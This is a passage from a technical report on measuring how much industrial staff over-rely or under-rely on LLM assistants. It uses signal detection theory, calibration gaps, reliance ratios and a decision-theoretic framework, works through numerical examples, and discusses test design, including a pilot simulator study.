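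When needless rejections are very rare, it is also hard to tell why someone is catching fewer errors. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses this problem for people who watch for rare events over long periods and detect fewer of them as time passes. Suppose an engineer catches 70% of wrong answers in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, and needlessly rejects 1% of correct answers in the morning. If she has become more lenient, that 1% should fall to about 0.2% in the afternoon. If she is tired and less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, it should stay the same or rise. Among 160 correct answers, this is the difference between one or two needless rejections and probably none, which is far too small to show which explanation is right. The explanation matters because a break would help if she is tired, but if she has become more lenient, she needs a reminder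 of the consequences of an error.

The opposite problem arises when people or machines catch nearly every error. Chen and colleagues had five LLMs review recommendations from another AI system, and together the reviewers caught over 99% of the planted errors. As the explanations attached to the recommendations became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible reviewer rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Chen and colleagues interpret this mainly as a shift in criterion. The reviewer certainly rejected more, but it is much harder to tell whether its sensitivity also changed. If its hit rate began at 99%, it would have to rise to 99.995% to keep d′ constant, and no test of ordinary size could detect that difference.

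### Errors that look perfectly normal

The formulas assume that suspicion varies as much among wrong answers as among correct ones. This is doubtful for LLMs, because some of their errors are obvious and others are almost impossible to notice. The distribution of suspicion would then be wider for wrong answers than for correct ones.

A single pair of H and F can't reveal this, but confidence ratings can. Instead of only accepting or rejecting each answer, the engineer rates it from 1 (certainly correct) to 6 (certainly wrong). The team then calculates d′ several times from the same ratings, each time drawing the line between acceptance and rejection in a different place. Her results might look like this:

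| Ratings counted as a rejection | Wrong answers rejected (of 40) | Correct answers rejected (of 160) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 18 | 4 | 1.83 |
| 5 and 6 | 28 | 24 | 1.56 |
| 4 to 6 | 33 | 55 | 1.34 |
| 3 to 6 | 36 | 93 | 1.08 |
| 2 to 6 | 38 | 126 | 0.85 |

If the two curves were equally wide, d′ would be about the same in every row, and a graph of z(H) against z(F) would be a straight line with a slope of 1. Here the slope is about 0.64, so suspicion varies roughly one and a half times as much among wrong answers as among right ones. Cacioli found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 when he treated LLMs as the observers, which suggests that unequal widths are at least common in that setting.

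If the curve for wrong answers is 1.5 times as wide and still fits the engineer's own hit and false-alarm rates, then rejecting 80% of correct answers would leave her accepting about 1.5 wrong ones instead of 0.33. Her total cost would be about 204 instead of 144. No threshold would have a lower total cost than checking everything, because some wrong answers arouse less suspicion than almost any correct one. Her actual cost is still 624, so her use of the tool still counts as misuse, but using it well would no longer produce the small saving.

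Ratings let the team estimate the widths of the two distributions separately and calculate the threshold whose errors do the least harm. To measure only how well engineers tell wrong answers from correct ones, the team can use the area under the ROC curve. According to Wixted, this area is often more robust than d′ in applied work because it doesn't depend on the exact shape of the distributions. But it gives no threshold, so it can't show misuse or disuse by itself.

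Ratings help least when accepting a wrong answer is far worse than rejecting a right one. The best threshold then lies among the most convincing wrong answers, and a test with 40 errors will contain at most one or two of those.

### Answers and people that differ

The uncertainty figures for d′ and c assume that the 200 judgments are independent. If an obsolete manual caused several of the wrong answers, an engineer who doesn't know it is obsolete will probably miss them all. The team would then see H vary between documents more than chance would explain. Suppose the 40 wrong answers come in eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. They then provide only about as much information as 13 independent answers, and the interval for d′ widens to about 0.8 to 2.3. Chen and colleagues obtained thousands of judgments from only 19 tasks, so they group the judgments by task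 in their main analysis to allow for such correlation.

An engineer's judgments can also affect one another. After catching a bad error, she may reject the next few answers regardless of their content, which would appear in the log as a run of rejections. This possible effect is one reason to randomize the order of the answers separately for each person.

Pooling different people's answers can distort the measures even more. Suppose two engineers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of +1 and the other a c of −1. Together they reject 74% of wrong answers and 26% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0. From the pooled figures, the engineers appear to have mediocre skill and no bias, but both are skilled and, if the best criterion is 0, one is misusing the model and the other is disusing it. The plant should therefore calculate d′ and c for each person before averaging.

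### Answers that are partly wrong

To apply the theory, someone must mark every answer correct or wrong, and the rule for marking omissions can change the result a lot. Suppose 10 of the engineer's 24 needless rejections were of answers with an omission that the rule didn't count as an error, and none of the answers she accepted had one. If the team starts counting these omissions as errors, she rejected 38 of 50 wrong answers and needlessly rejected 14 of the other 150. Her d′ rises from 1.56 to about 2.03, although her decisions are the same.

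The warning signs are that experts disagree about how to mark an answer, and that engineers give good reasons for rejections marked as needless. Langer and colleagues face a harder version of the problem because they want to apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

Another approach is fuzzy signal detection, in which an event can be partly a signal. *Driver’s Personality and Behavior for Boosting Automobile Security and Sensing Health Problems* uses it in a case study of drivers in Mexico City. With this method, a team could mark a summary as, say, 30% wrong. But someone would have to justify the 30%, and marking the summary claim by claim is probably easier.

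### Checking as a third option

So far, we have assumed that an engineer who doubts an answer rejects it and does the work herself. In practice, she can often check the cited source first, which takes less time. Suppose a needless rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a quick check as a loss of 0.2, and that the check never leads her to reject a correct answer. Checking all 200 answers then gives a loss of 40, plus 50 for each error she misses.

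With the model that is right 80% of the time, the quick look has a lower expected loss than the best criterion if it catches at least 95% of the errors. With the 98% model and a d′ of 1.56, catching about 77% is enough. An imperfect check is therefore more likely to be good enough with the more reliable model. The quick look also helps an engineer more than changing her criterion can, because the source gives her new evidence. Yamani and colleagues cite a study of older automation in which higher risk made participants more accurate, but also made them spend more time verifying the automation's responses.

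If the team doesn't record checks separately, the results become hard to interpret. Counting every check as a rejection raises both H and F and makes the engineer seem more distrustful than she is. Counting only her final decision gives a d′ that combines her judgment with the quality of the source. The team can spot the problem in the log, where many "accepted" answers will have long decision times and opened documents. To fix it, the team can record all three actions and estimate two thresholds, one between accepting and checking and the other between checking and rejecting, as with confidence ratings.

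### Disagreement about costs

An error in the cost ratio leaves no trace in the data, since H and F are the same whatever the errors cost. The only way to find out how much it matters is to repeat the calculation with different ratios. For the engineer and the original model:

| Cost ratio | Best criterion | Engineer's cost | Best cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.14 | 84 | 77 |
| 50 | −1.62 | 624 | 144 |
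| 500 | −3.09 | 6,024 | 159 |

She accepts the model's output too readily in all three cases. But at a ratio of 5, her policy costs only 8% more than the best one, so retraining her would hardly be worthwhile. At a ratio of 500, the best policy is practically the same as checking everything. The finding that she misuses the model is therefore more certain than any estimate of what the misuse costs.

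With the 98% model, whether she trusts it too much or too little depends on the ratio. Her c of +0.26 is slightly too trusting at a ratio of 50, but at a ratio of 5 the best criterion is about +1.46, so the same behaviour counts as disuse. If planners and reviewers can't agree on the ratio to within a factor of ten, they may not be able to agree on which error a colleague is making.

The formula also uses only average costs, so it treats 1,000 wrong acceptances that cost 50 each the same as 999 that cost nothing and one that costs 50,000. Lynn and colleagues criticise traditional signal detection work for ignoring this kind of variation. A plant that could not survive the single large loss has good reason to be more cautious than c* suggests.

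### What Bayesian fitting can repair

Bayesian fitting starts from a plausible range for each unknown quantity and narrows it as data come in. A hierarchical version estimates each engineer's d′ and c together with the spread between engineers. An engineer who has judged only a few wrong answers gets an estimate close to the group's average, which can move further from it as she judges more. This avoids infinite values without an arbitrary correction and keeps lenient and suspicious engineers from cancelling each other out. The fit can also allow for distributions of unequal width and for answers that share a cause.

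The main advantage of the fit for measuring misuse is that it can give a range for the gap between c and c* that reflects uncertainty in the model's error rate, the cost ratio and the engineer's judgments. A result such as "a 97% chance that she leans too far towards acceptance" is also easier to act on than separate intervals for d′ and c.

The method can't make up for errors that nobody tested. If 20 engineers judge the same four wrong answers, the team has 80 judgments, which may be enough to show how the engineers differ from one another. But four errors are too few to show much about how anyone would do on a fifth. The starting assumptions then largely determine the estimate of d′, so the team should repeat the fit with a different starting range. If the conclusion changes, the team needs to test more wrong answers before advising anyone to trust the model more or less.

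## Other measures of the gap, and when to choose them

Some measures of the gap between trust and reliability also use what the engineer would have answered alone, or how sure she is, so they can show things that d′ and c can't. Nobody appears to have published results from plant staff for any of these measures, so the figures below come mostly from members of the public.

### Comparing the user's confidence with the model's

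A model assigns a probability to its answer, but users normally see only the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of the model's own uncertainty reaches the user. Their procedure for multiple-choice questions has three steps:

1. Put the question to the model and record the probability of its preferred answer.
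2. Ask the model to explain that answer.
3. Show people the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct.

For short-answer questions, the model also judged whether its own answer was true, and the probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence.

The researchers then compared both sets of confidence figures with the truth. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

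ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose an engineer rates 100 answers from a document-search assistant. She gives 60 of them a 90% chance of being right, and 48 of those (80%) are right. She gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 28 of those (70%) are right. She is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second, each by 10 points, so her ECE is 0.10. Yet she expects 78 correct answers in total and gets 76, so a single overall estimate would make her look almost perfectly calibrated. ECE ignores the direction of each mismatch, so the team should report the groups separately.

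The calibration gap is the difference between the users' calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs, which measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The engineer's AUC is about 0.57 if ties count as half. If the model's own scores have an AUC of 0.75, the discrimination gap is 0.18.

In the first experiment, 122 US residents saw the models' ordinary explanations. Another 179 saw explanations that varied in length and stated certainty. The "matched" columns below come from this second group and cover only cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence.

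| Model | ECE: model | ECE: users | ECE: users, matched | AUC: model | AUC: users | AUC: users, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Users who read the ordinary explanations told right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. With GPT-4o mini they were nearly as well calibrated as the model, but their AUC was no higher than in the other groups. A plant that measured only calibration would have missed the problem. (GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions and the other two answered multiple-choice ones, so the better calibration may be due to the questions.)

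Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling which were right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Confidence rose with each increase in length. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the barest version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A plant comparing two assistants should therefore record the length of their answers, because staff may trust one assistant more just because its answers are longer.

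The matched results are simulated. Steyvers and colleagues showed a balanced mix of wordings, then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best result from the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations (an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20).

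In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves. Matched wording helped them judge the model's answers but did not make their own more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of knowledge, since a person may suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. An engineer who can open the source document might benefit more.

The size of the calibration gap also depends on the mix of questions. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. A person who expected the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident in the model on this set. A plant should therefore measure calibration on its normal mix of questions.

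The main weakness of both gaps is that confidence, like a trust score, isn't the same as reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at only 0.43 with how often they followed its advice.

### Counting changes of mind

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure behaviour directly. As in the earlier measure of switching after advice, an engineer answers first, sees the advice and can then revise. The difference is that they count good and bad switches separately, with two ratios:

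RAIR = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where her first answer was wrong and the advice was correct

RSR = correct answers kept ÷ cases where her first answer was correct and the advice was wrong

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance, and RSR stands for relative self-reliance. A low RAIR suggests disuse, and a low RSR suggests misuse. A perfect user would score 1 on both.

Suppose an engineer and the assistant both judge which of 100 pumps needed repair. The engineer is right about 70 and the assistant about 80, and their errors are unrelated.

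| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Her first answer right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Her first answer wrong** | 24 | 6 |

If she switches in 18 of the 24 cases where only the assistant is right, her RAIR is 0.75. If she keeps her answer in 7 of the 14 cases where only she is right, her RSR is 0.50. She ends with 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 correct answers, one more than the assistant alone. Because her RSR is based on only 14 cases, its 95% interval is roughly 0.25 to 0.75, so a plant needs several hundred judgments to learn much about one person.

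The ratios leave out the six pumps that the engineer and the assistant both got wrong, because without a disagreement there was no reliance to observe. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts the ratios to initial disagreements for the same reason. This restriction suits studies of how people respond to advice, but in a plant the excluded cases may be the most dangerous. Once the assistant confirms an engineer's mistake, she has no reason left to check it. Signal detection counts all six pumps as wrong acceptances.

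Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The advice came from a conventional classifier, not an LLM. Half the participants saw only its prediction, while the others also saw the words that had influenced it most.

| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

The explanations raised RAIR (p = 0.05) but did not significantly change RSR. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced disuse, and that participants without explanations were already good at recognising wrong advice.

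The second conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. An RSR of 71.9% means that participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time. They seem to have ignored most advice whether it was good or bad. Subtracting one switching rate from the other shows this at once:

RAIR − (1 − RSR)

The result is about 1 percentage point without explanations and 8 with them. A person who switched at random would get 0. The explanations may have helped people a little in telling good advice from bad, but the uncertainty is large enough that people may simply have switched more often.

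The classifier was right 86% of the time in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. Choosing these reviews gave them enough wrong advice to measure RSR, but it also made it reasonable for participants to follow the classifier less. The low RAIR is therefore weak evidence of disuse in ordinary conditions.

RAIR and RSR are each of little use alone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only highlighted features, but lowered RSR by somewhere between 1 and 25% compared with no explanation. A vendor who reported only the RAIR result could present overreliance as an improvement.

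Researchers also disagree on the labels. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that a switch from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review adds that little work has examined whether the schemes are valid across fields.

### Separating how much from when

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows an AI system's advice from whether she follows it in the right cases. This resolves an apparent conflict between two common findings. A person and an AI system together often do worse than the system alone, which suggests that the person should follow its advice more. But when researchers examine individual decisions, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong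 advice, which suggests that she should follow it less.

They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI system. They then compare four scores:

- **Baseline (R₀):** the better of always following the person's first answer and always following the AI system.
- **Benchmark (R):** the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each side is to be right in each kind of case, and picks accordingly.
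- **Constrained benchmark (Rᵐ):** the score of the same ideal decision-maker if she had to follow the AI system exactly as often as the real person does.
- **Actual score (B):** what the person achieves.

The losses are then:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Dividing by R − R₀ expresses each loss as a share of what the two could gain by working together.

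Suppose an engineer and an assistant disagree about whether each of 100 pumps needs repair, so exactly one of them is right about each pump. Past records show how often each is right for three kinds of symptom.

| Symptom | Disagreements | Assistant right | Engineer right | Times she follows the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 40 | 90% | 10% | 35 |
| Temperature | 30 | 60% | 40% | 10 |
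| Leaks | 30 | 20% | 80% | 5 |

The baseline is always following the assistant, which gives 60 correct decisions. The ideal decision-maker follows it on vibration and temperature but not on leaks, and gets 78. The engineer follows the assistant only 50 times. At that rate she could get at most 74, by following it on all 40 vibration cases and 10 of the temperature cases. She actually gets about 67.

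She follows the assistant in 50% of disagreements when the ideal is 70%, so this is disuse. But only 4 of her 11 lost decisions come from following it too seldom (a reliance loss of 22%), and the other 7 come from following it in the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 39%). Telling her that the assistant is good at vibration and poor at leaks would therefore be better than telling her to trust it more. The two losses are not fully separate in practice, and Guo and colleagues admit that an action aimed at one will probably change the other.

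Instead of counting correct decisions, the team can assign a loss to each final decision, whoever proposed it, such as a large loss for leaving a failing pump in service and a small one for opening a healthy pump. This differs from the earlier cost ratio, which is based on the assumption that an engineer who rejects an answer then does the work correctly by hand.

The benchmark is the hardest number to estimate. If every case is different, you can't tell from the data how likely each side was to be right, only who was right. The ideal decision-maker then has perfect hindsight and would get all 100 disagreements right in the pump example. The engineer's discrimination loss would rise from 39% to 58%, although part of that would come from outcomes no one could have foreseen. The alternative is to group similar cases, as in the table. Guo and colleagues used hindsight for their main results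 and report that grouping led to the same conclusions.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, none of which involved industrial work. In one, participants answered questions from a US law school entrance test with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but that this caused very little of the loss. Nearly all of it came from misjudging which questions to follow the advice on.

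In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. This is worth checking before a plant spends money on training. If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, it is sensible to use either the person or the AI system alone, whichever is better. In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

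Other work also suggests that telling good advice from bad is the harder problem. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people often fail to follow correct advice or to override wrong advice, and that added support such as explanations has rarely helped as much as hoped. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that explanations helped them spot it.

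The method's main limitation for plants is that it allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI system's. It doesn't account for an engineer who opens the work order or combines part of the assistant's diagnosis with part of her own.

### Estimating the gap during a conversation

All the measures so far need someone to establish the right answers, usually after the event. *CRiDiT* (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust; Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates the gap after every exchange. It keeps two scores between 0 and 1, M for the machine's trustworthiness and H for the user's trust. It reports too much trust when H − M is above a set threshold, and too little when H − M is below the negative of that threshold.

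M starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. A hidden observer then enters each good or bad event with a severity from 0 to 1, and the software turns it into weights for "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". M is the weight for "trustworthy" plus half the weight for "undecided". One flaw of the greatest severity changes the estimate like this:

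| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Undecided | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.850 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.925 |
| Weights for the flaw | 0.054 | 0.504 | 0.442 | |
| Combined | 0.699 | 0.235 | 0.066 | 0.73 |

To combine the two rows, the software multiplies each weight in one by each weight in the other. Where the rows agree, or one is undecided, the product goes to the shared conclusion. Where they conflict (0.850 × 0.504 = 0.428), the software divides the product between the two sides in proportion to their weights. This rule keeps a large amount of good evidence from erasing a serious flaw.

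H starts from a questionnaire. After each answer, the user accepts or rejects it and rates its reliability and predictability, the importance of the task and her own confidence. The accept-or-reject decision has about 85% of the influence on H and the ratings have the rest. The software represents her trust as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and calculates:

H = belief + base rate × uncertainty

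With a belief of 0.6, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a base rate of 0.5, for example, H is 0.70.

Ding and colleagues tried the system with 15 people on invented hiring, financial and legal tasks, and logged 144 steps. One participant in the legal scenario began with an H of 0.658, so the system reported too little trust before they had asked anything. Later in the session, a second flaw lowered M to 0.492 while H was 0.876, a gap of +0.384. One step later, H fell to 0.650. The gap was large mostly because the observer lowered M before the participant had seen the flawed answer.

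Across all sessions, H did not change after 16 of 25 flaws. The log doesn't show whether the person in each case missed the flaw or noticed it and didn't mind.

Ding and colleagues are frank about the system's limits:

- **Starting value.** All 15 sessions opened with a report of too little trust, simply because the benchmark score was higher than anyone's questionnaire score.
- **Evidence.** M reflects the observer's opinion of each event. It is not a measurement of the answers. If a user wrote a confusing question and got a poor answer, the system could lower M for it.
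- **Weights.** The researchers chose the weights during pilot runs to produce plausible behaviour and have not validated them. Nor have they shown that H and M are on the same scale.
- **Thresholds.** They set the strictest threshold (0.06) for the legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, yet the system signalled a problem least often there. Overall it did so on 103 of 144 steps, which is far too often for staff to take seriously.
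- **Cause.** The gap shows that H and M differ but not which of them is wrong.

A plant could fix the starting value by replacing the benchmark score with the plant's own exam result for the task, and Ding and colleagues propose something similar. The deeper problem is that H would still rise when a user accepts answers, whether or not they are correct. An engineer who accepts ten correct answers in a row from an assistant that is right 80% of the time could get a warning about too much trust, even though every decision was right. For now, CRiDiT is a research tool, and a plant should not use its gap as evidence of misuse or disuse.

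### Which measure suits which task

The choice depends largely on whether the engineer has an answer of her own before she asks. When she looks up an operating limit, she usually doesn't. If she had to guess the containment's design pressure first, she would nearly always be wrong, leaving almost no cases for calculating RSR. Confidence ratings suit such lookups better. They also take only a few seconds per answer, so a team already running a signal detection test can easily add them.

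Diagnosis is different because an experienced engineer usually has her own view of the fault. Old faults are good test cases because the mechanics who opened the equipment recorded what they found. The team can hide that record, ask the engineer for her diagnosis, show her the assistant's diagnosis, and let her revise her own. One plant may have only a few dozen suitable faults, in which case several plants would have to pool theirs.

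Guo's method needs many decisions of a few recurring kinds. Condition reports are probably the best source, because there are many of them and someone must decide whether each one affects safety. A panel of experts can determine the right answers for a sample of reports. If an LLM recommended a decision on each report, the team could work out which kinds of report reviewers should follow its recommendation on.

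Drafts of licensing chapters are the worst fit, because the reviewer has no answer of their own before reading the draft. Reviewers can still rate their confidence in each claim, and the team can calculate d′ from those ratings.

| Measure | First answer from the user | Confidence ratings | Known costs | Known truth | Industrial tasks that can supply this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ and c | No | Helpful | Only to find the best criterion | Yes | Document search, operating limits, separate claims in a draft |
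| Calibration and discrimination gaps | No | Yes, from the user and the model | No | Yes | Operating limits and document search, if the vendor provides the model's scores |
| RAIR and RSR | Yes | No | No | Yes | Diagnosis of past equipment faults |
| Reliance and discrimination loss | Yes | No | Yes, or one point per correct decision | Yes, for many similar cases | Screening of condition reports, diagnosis pooled across plants |
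| CRiDiT | No | Yes, after every answer | No, but the threshold should reflect the risk | No, but an observer must judge each event | Simulator exercises in which an instructor inserts the flaws |

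## Testing with operators and engineers

Every measure of misuse and disuse needs data from the people who will use the model, and very little such data exists for industrial staff. A plant collecting its own data has to decide who takes part, how realistic the task is, how many wrong answers to include, how long the test lasts, and whether people work alone or in crews.

### Who takes part

Most experiments use students or online volunteers, because there are few operators and their time is expensive. But expertise can change the direction of an effect as well as its size, so applying a correction factor to students' results isn't enough to predict how operators will respond. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a study design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), cites a finding that certifying an AI system raises novices' trust in it but may lower the trust of experts,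 who can see the certificate as marketing.

An engineer's ability to spot a wrong answer also depends on how much she knows about the question, so the test should measure that knowledge directly. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, tested nine people and 29 LLMs on the same 40 questions. The people averaged 45% and the LLMs 56%, and seven of the LLMs beat the best person, who scored 67.5%. Nine people is a small panel, and the paper leaves a larger study with credentialed specialists to future work. Still, if a plant's engineers knew the answers to fewer than half of the test questions, they would have to catch many errors by checking documents. A test that didn't let them do so would underestimate how well they catch errors at work.

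Some participants know too much about AI to be convinced by a made-up system. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, excluded computer science students from their laboratory sessions because they were less likely to believe that the fictional AI system giving the advice was real. Staff who use the real assistant every day may be just as hard to convince, so it is safer to show them answers that the real model has given.

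### How realistic the task is

Like the model's exam, the test should use questions from real work, such as closed work orders. Participants should have their usual documents and about as much time as usual. They should also know no more about the right answer than they would at work, and test designers can easily get this wrong.

In *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, Jo (2026) gave aircraft technicians the official title of a maintenance procedure and asked them to search for the procedure in their own words. Because they knew the title, they could tell whether the search had found the right procedure. A technician at work often doesn't know it, and the manuals contain similar titles, such as "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal". The experiment can therefore show how well the search works, but not how often someone would open the wrong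 procedure and follow it.

The stakes are the hardest part to reproduce. Peters and Scharlau paid their three best laboratory participants a bonus of €40, and acknowledge that the stakes in medicine or law are far higher. A plant can't put its equipment at risk for an experiment, but it can have participants' usual reviewers read their decisions, so that careless decisions at least have social consequences.

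### How many wrong answers to include

On average, 200 answers from a model that is 98% correct contain about four wrong ones. If an engineer rejects two of the four, the 95% interval for the share of errors she catches runs from about 7 to 93%, which is too wide to be of much use. There is also a 9% chance that the 200 answers contain at most one error. If she rejects 28 of 40 wrong answers, the interval narrows to about 53 to 83%. But collecting 40 genuine errors requires about 2,000 answers, which would take her about 100 hours to check at three minutes each.

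The usual solution is to seed errors. The best ones are wrong answers the model gave in its own exam, because errors that people invent may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. But replacing 36 of the correct answers with seeded errors makes 20% of the answers wrong, ten times the rate at work.

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and know it best from visual search. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) lists low prevalence among the main difficulties of searching baggage for weapons. People who rarely find a target may stop looking sooner or need stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Needing stronger evidence is partly rational, since the same doubtful shape is less likely to be a gun when guns are rare.

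Signal detection theory shows how large the effect could be. Take the engineer from the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.56 and a wrong acceptance that costs 50 times as much as a needless rejection. If she adjusted perfectly to the share of wrong answers, she would behave like this:

| | Normal work (2% wrong) | Seeded test (20% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Best criterion** | −0.01 | −1.62 |
| **Wrong answers she rejects** | 79% | 99% |
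| **Correct answers she rejects** | 22% | 80% |

She would miss one error in a hundred in the test, but she misses one in five at work. Real people adjust less than this, and may not notice the higher error rate in a short test. The plant can't assume that people will adjust this much or that they won't adjust at all, so it should treat the detection rate from a heavily seeded test as optimistic.

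Seeding fewer errors keeps the test closer to normal work but saves less time. If the team adds one seeded error for every genuine one, the error rate rises only from 2% to about 4%, and an engineer still has to judge about 1,000 answers to see 40 errors. Sharing the work among 20 engineers, who should see different errors, reduces this to 50 answers each. The test then measures the group's average but provides almost no information about any one engineer.

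Evaluators can also take each number from the setting that measures it best. A seeded test can estimate d′, which in theory doesn't depend on how common errors are. Normal work can supply the false-alarm rate, because it includes plenty of correct answers. Suppose the engineer rejects 10% of correct answers at work. Then z(F) is −1.28, z(H) is d′ + z(F) = 1.56 − 1.28 = 0.28, and she should catch about 61% of errors. This estimate assumes that she reads as carefully at work as in the test. If rare errors also make her read less carefully, the true figure is lower.

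Airport security has long used seeding during live work. Software inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and a message informs the screener after her decision that it was a test. A plant could seed errors in an assistant's answers in the same way, but a wrong limit that reached an approved document would be a hazard, so the software would have to reveal each error before the engineer could copy it anywhere. Staff should know that test errors appear from time to time, even if they don't know when, because hiding the practice could damage their trust in the plant as well as in the assistant.

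### How long the test lasts, and who works together

People may check all of a new assistant's output during the first week and hardly any of it after three months without a visible error. A single session can't show this change. Participants in Zhou's experiment spent about 45 minutes on it, and even Peters and Scharlau's two sessions were less than ten days apart. A plant would learn more from short tests every month or two than from one long day of testing, and the short tests would be easier to fit around shifts.

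Operators work in crews and engineers have their work reviewed, so testing people individually can overestimate or underestimate misuse and disuse. Suppose two engineers each reject 70% of wrong answers and 15% of correct ones, independently. If one engineer's doubt is enough to reject an answer, the pair rejects 91% of the wrong answers and 28% of the correct ones. If both must doubt an answer to reject it, the pair rejects 49% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. The crew's rule for rejecting answers can therefore cause as much misuse or disuse as any member's attitude. In practice, the two engineers' judgments won't be independent, because a junior engineer may drop her doubts when a senior colleague accepts the answer.

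Testing operators in crews takes many people because each crew counts as one participant, so twenty operators in crews of four provide only five results. One compromise is to record each person's private judgment before the crew talks, and then the joint decision. Comparing the two shows how often discussion leads a crew to act on a member's doubt or to drop it.

### Experiments with pilots and maintenance technicians

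*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 23 volunteer pilots in a flight simulator to one of two assistants. One was Claude 3 Opus with retrieval from aircraft manuals, flying videos and runway information, which pilots could question by voice or text. The other was LISA, which monitors the aircraft's instruments, compares the readings with past accidents and gives short warnings unprompted.

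Both scenarios recreated real accidents at a hot mountain airport. In one, the engine delivered slightly too little power. The only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the right decision was not to take off. In the other, the aircraft was sound, but the wind favoured the more dangerous runway.

| Pilots who passed | Claude with retrieval | LISA |
|---|---|---|
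| **Weak engine** | 0% | 80% |
| **Dangerous runway** | 36% | 100% |

Arnold and colleagues attribute two simulated crashes directly to the LLM, and warn that a naive assistant can increase fatal accidents by hallucinating. If both attributions are right, the crashes are the clearest evidence so far of an LLM's wrong answers harming trained staff, though only in simulation. But the warning goes too far, because no group flew without an assistant, and the scenarios were hard enough that unaided pilots might have crashed just as often.

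The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of several differences between the assistants. LISA had live data and spoke without being asked, while Claude waited for questions. A pilot who never noticed the low engine speed had no reason to ask about it, so his crash would be neither misuse nor disuse. The experiment also had no flight in which the right choice was to ignore a warning, so an assistant that advised against every take-off would have scored perfectly with the weak engine.

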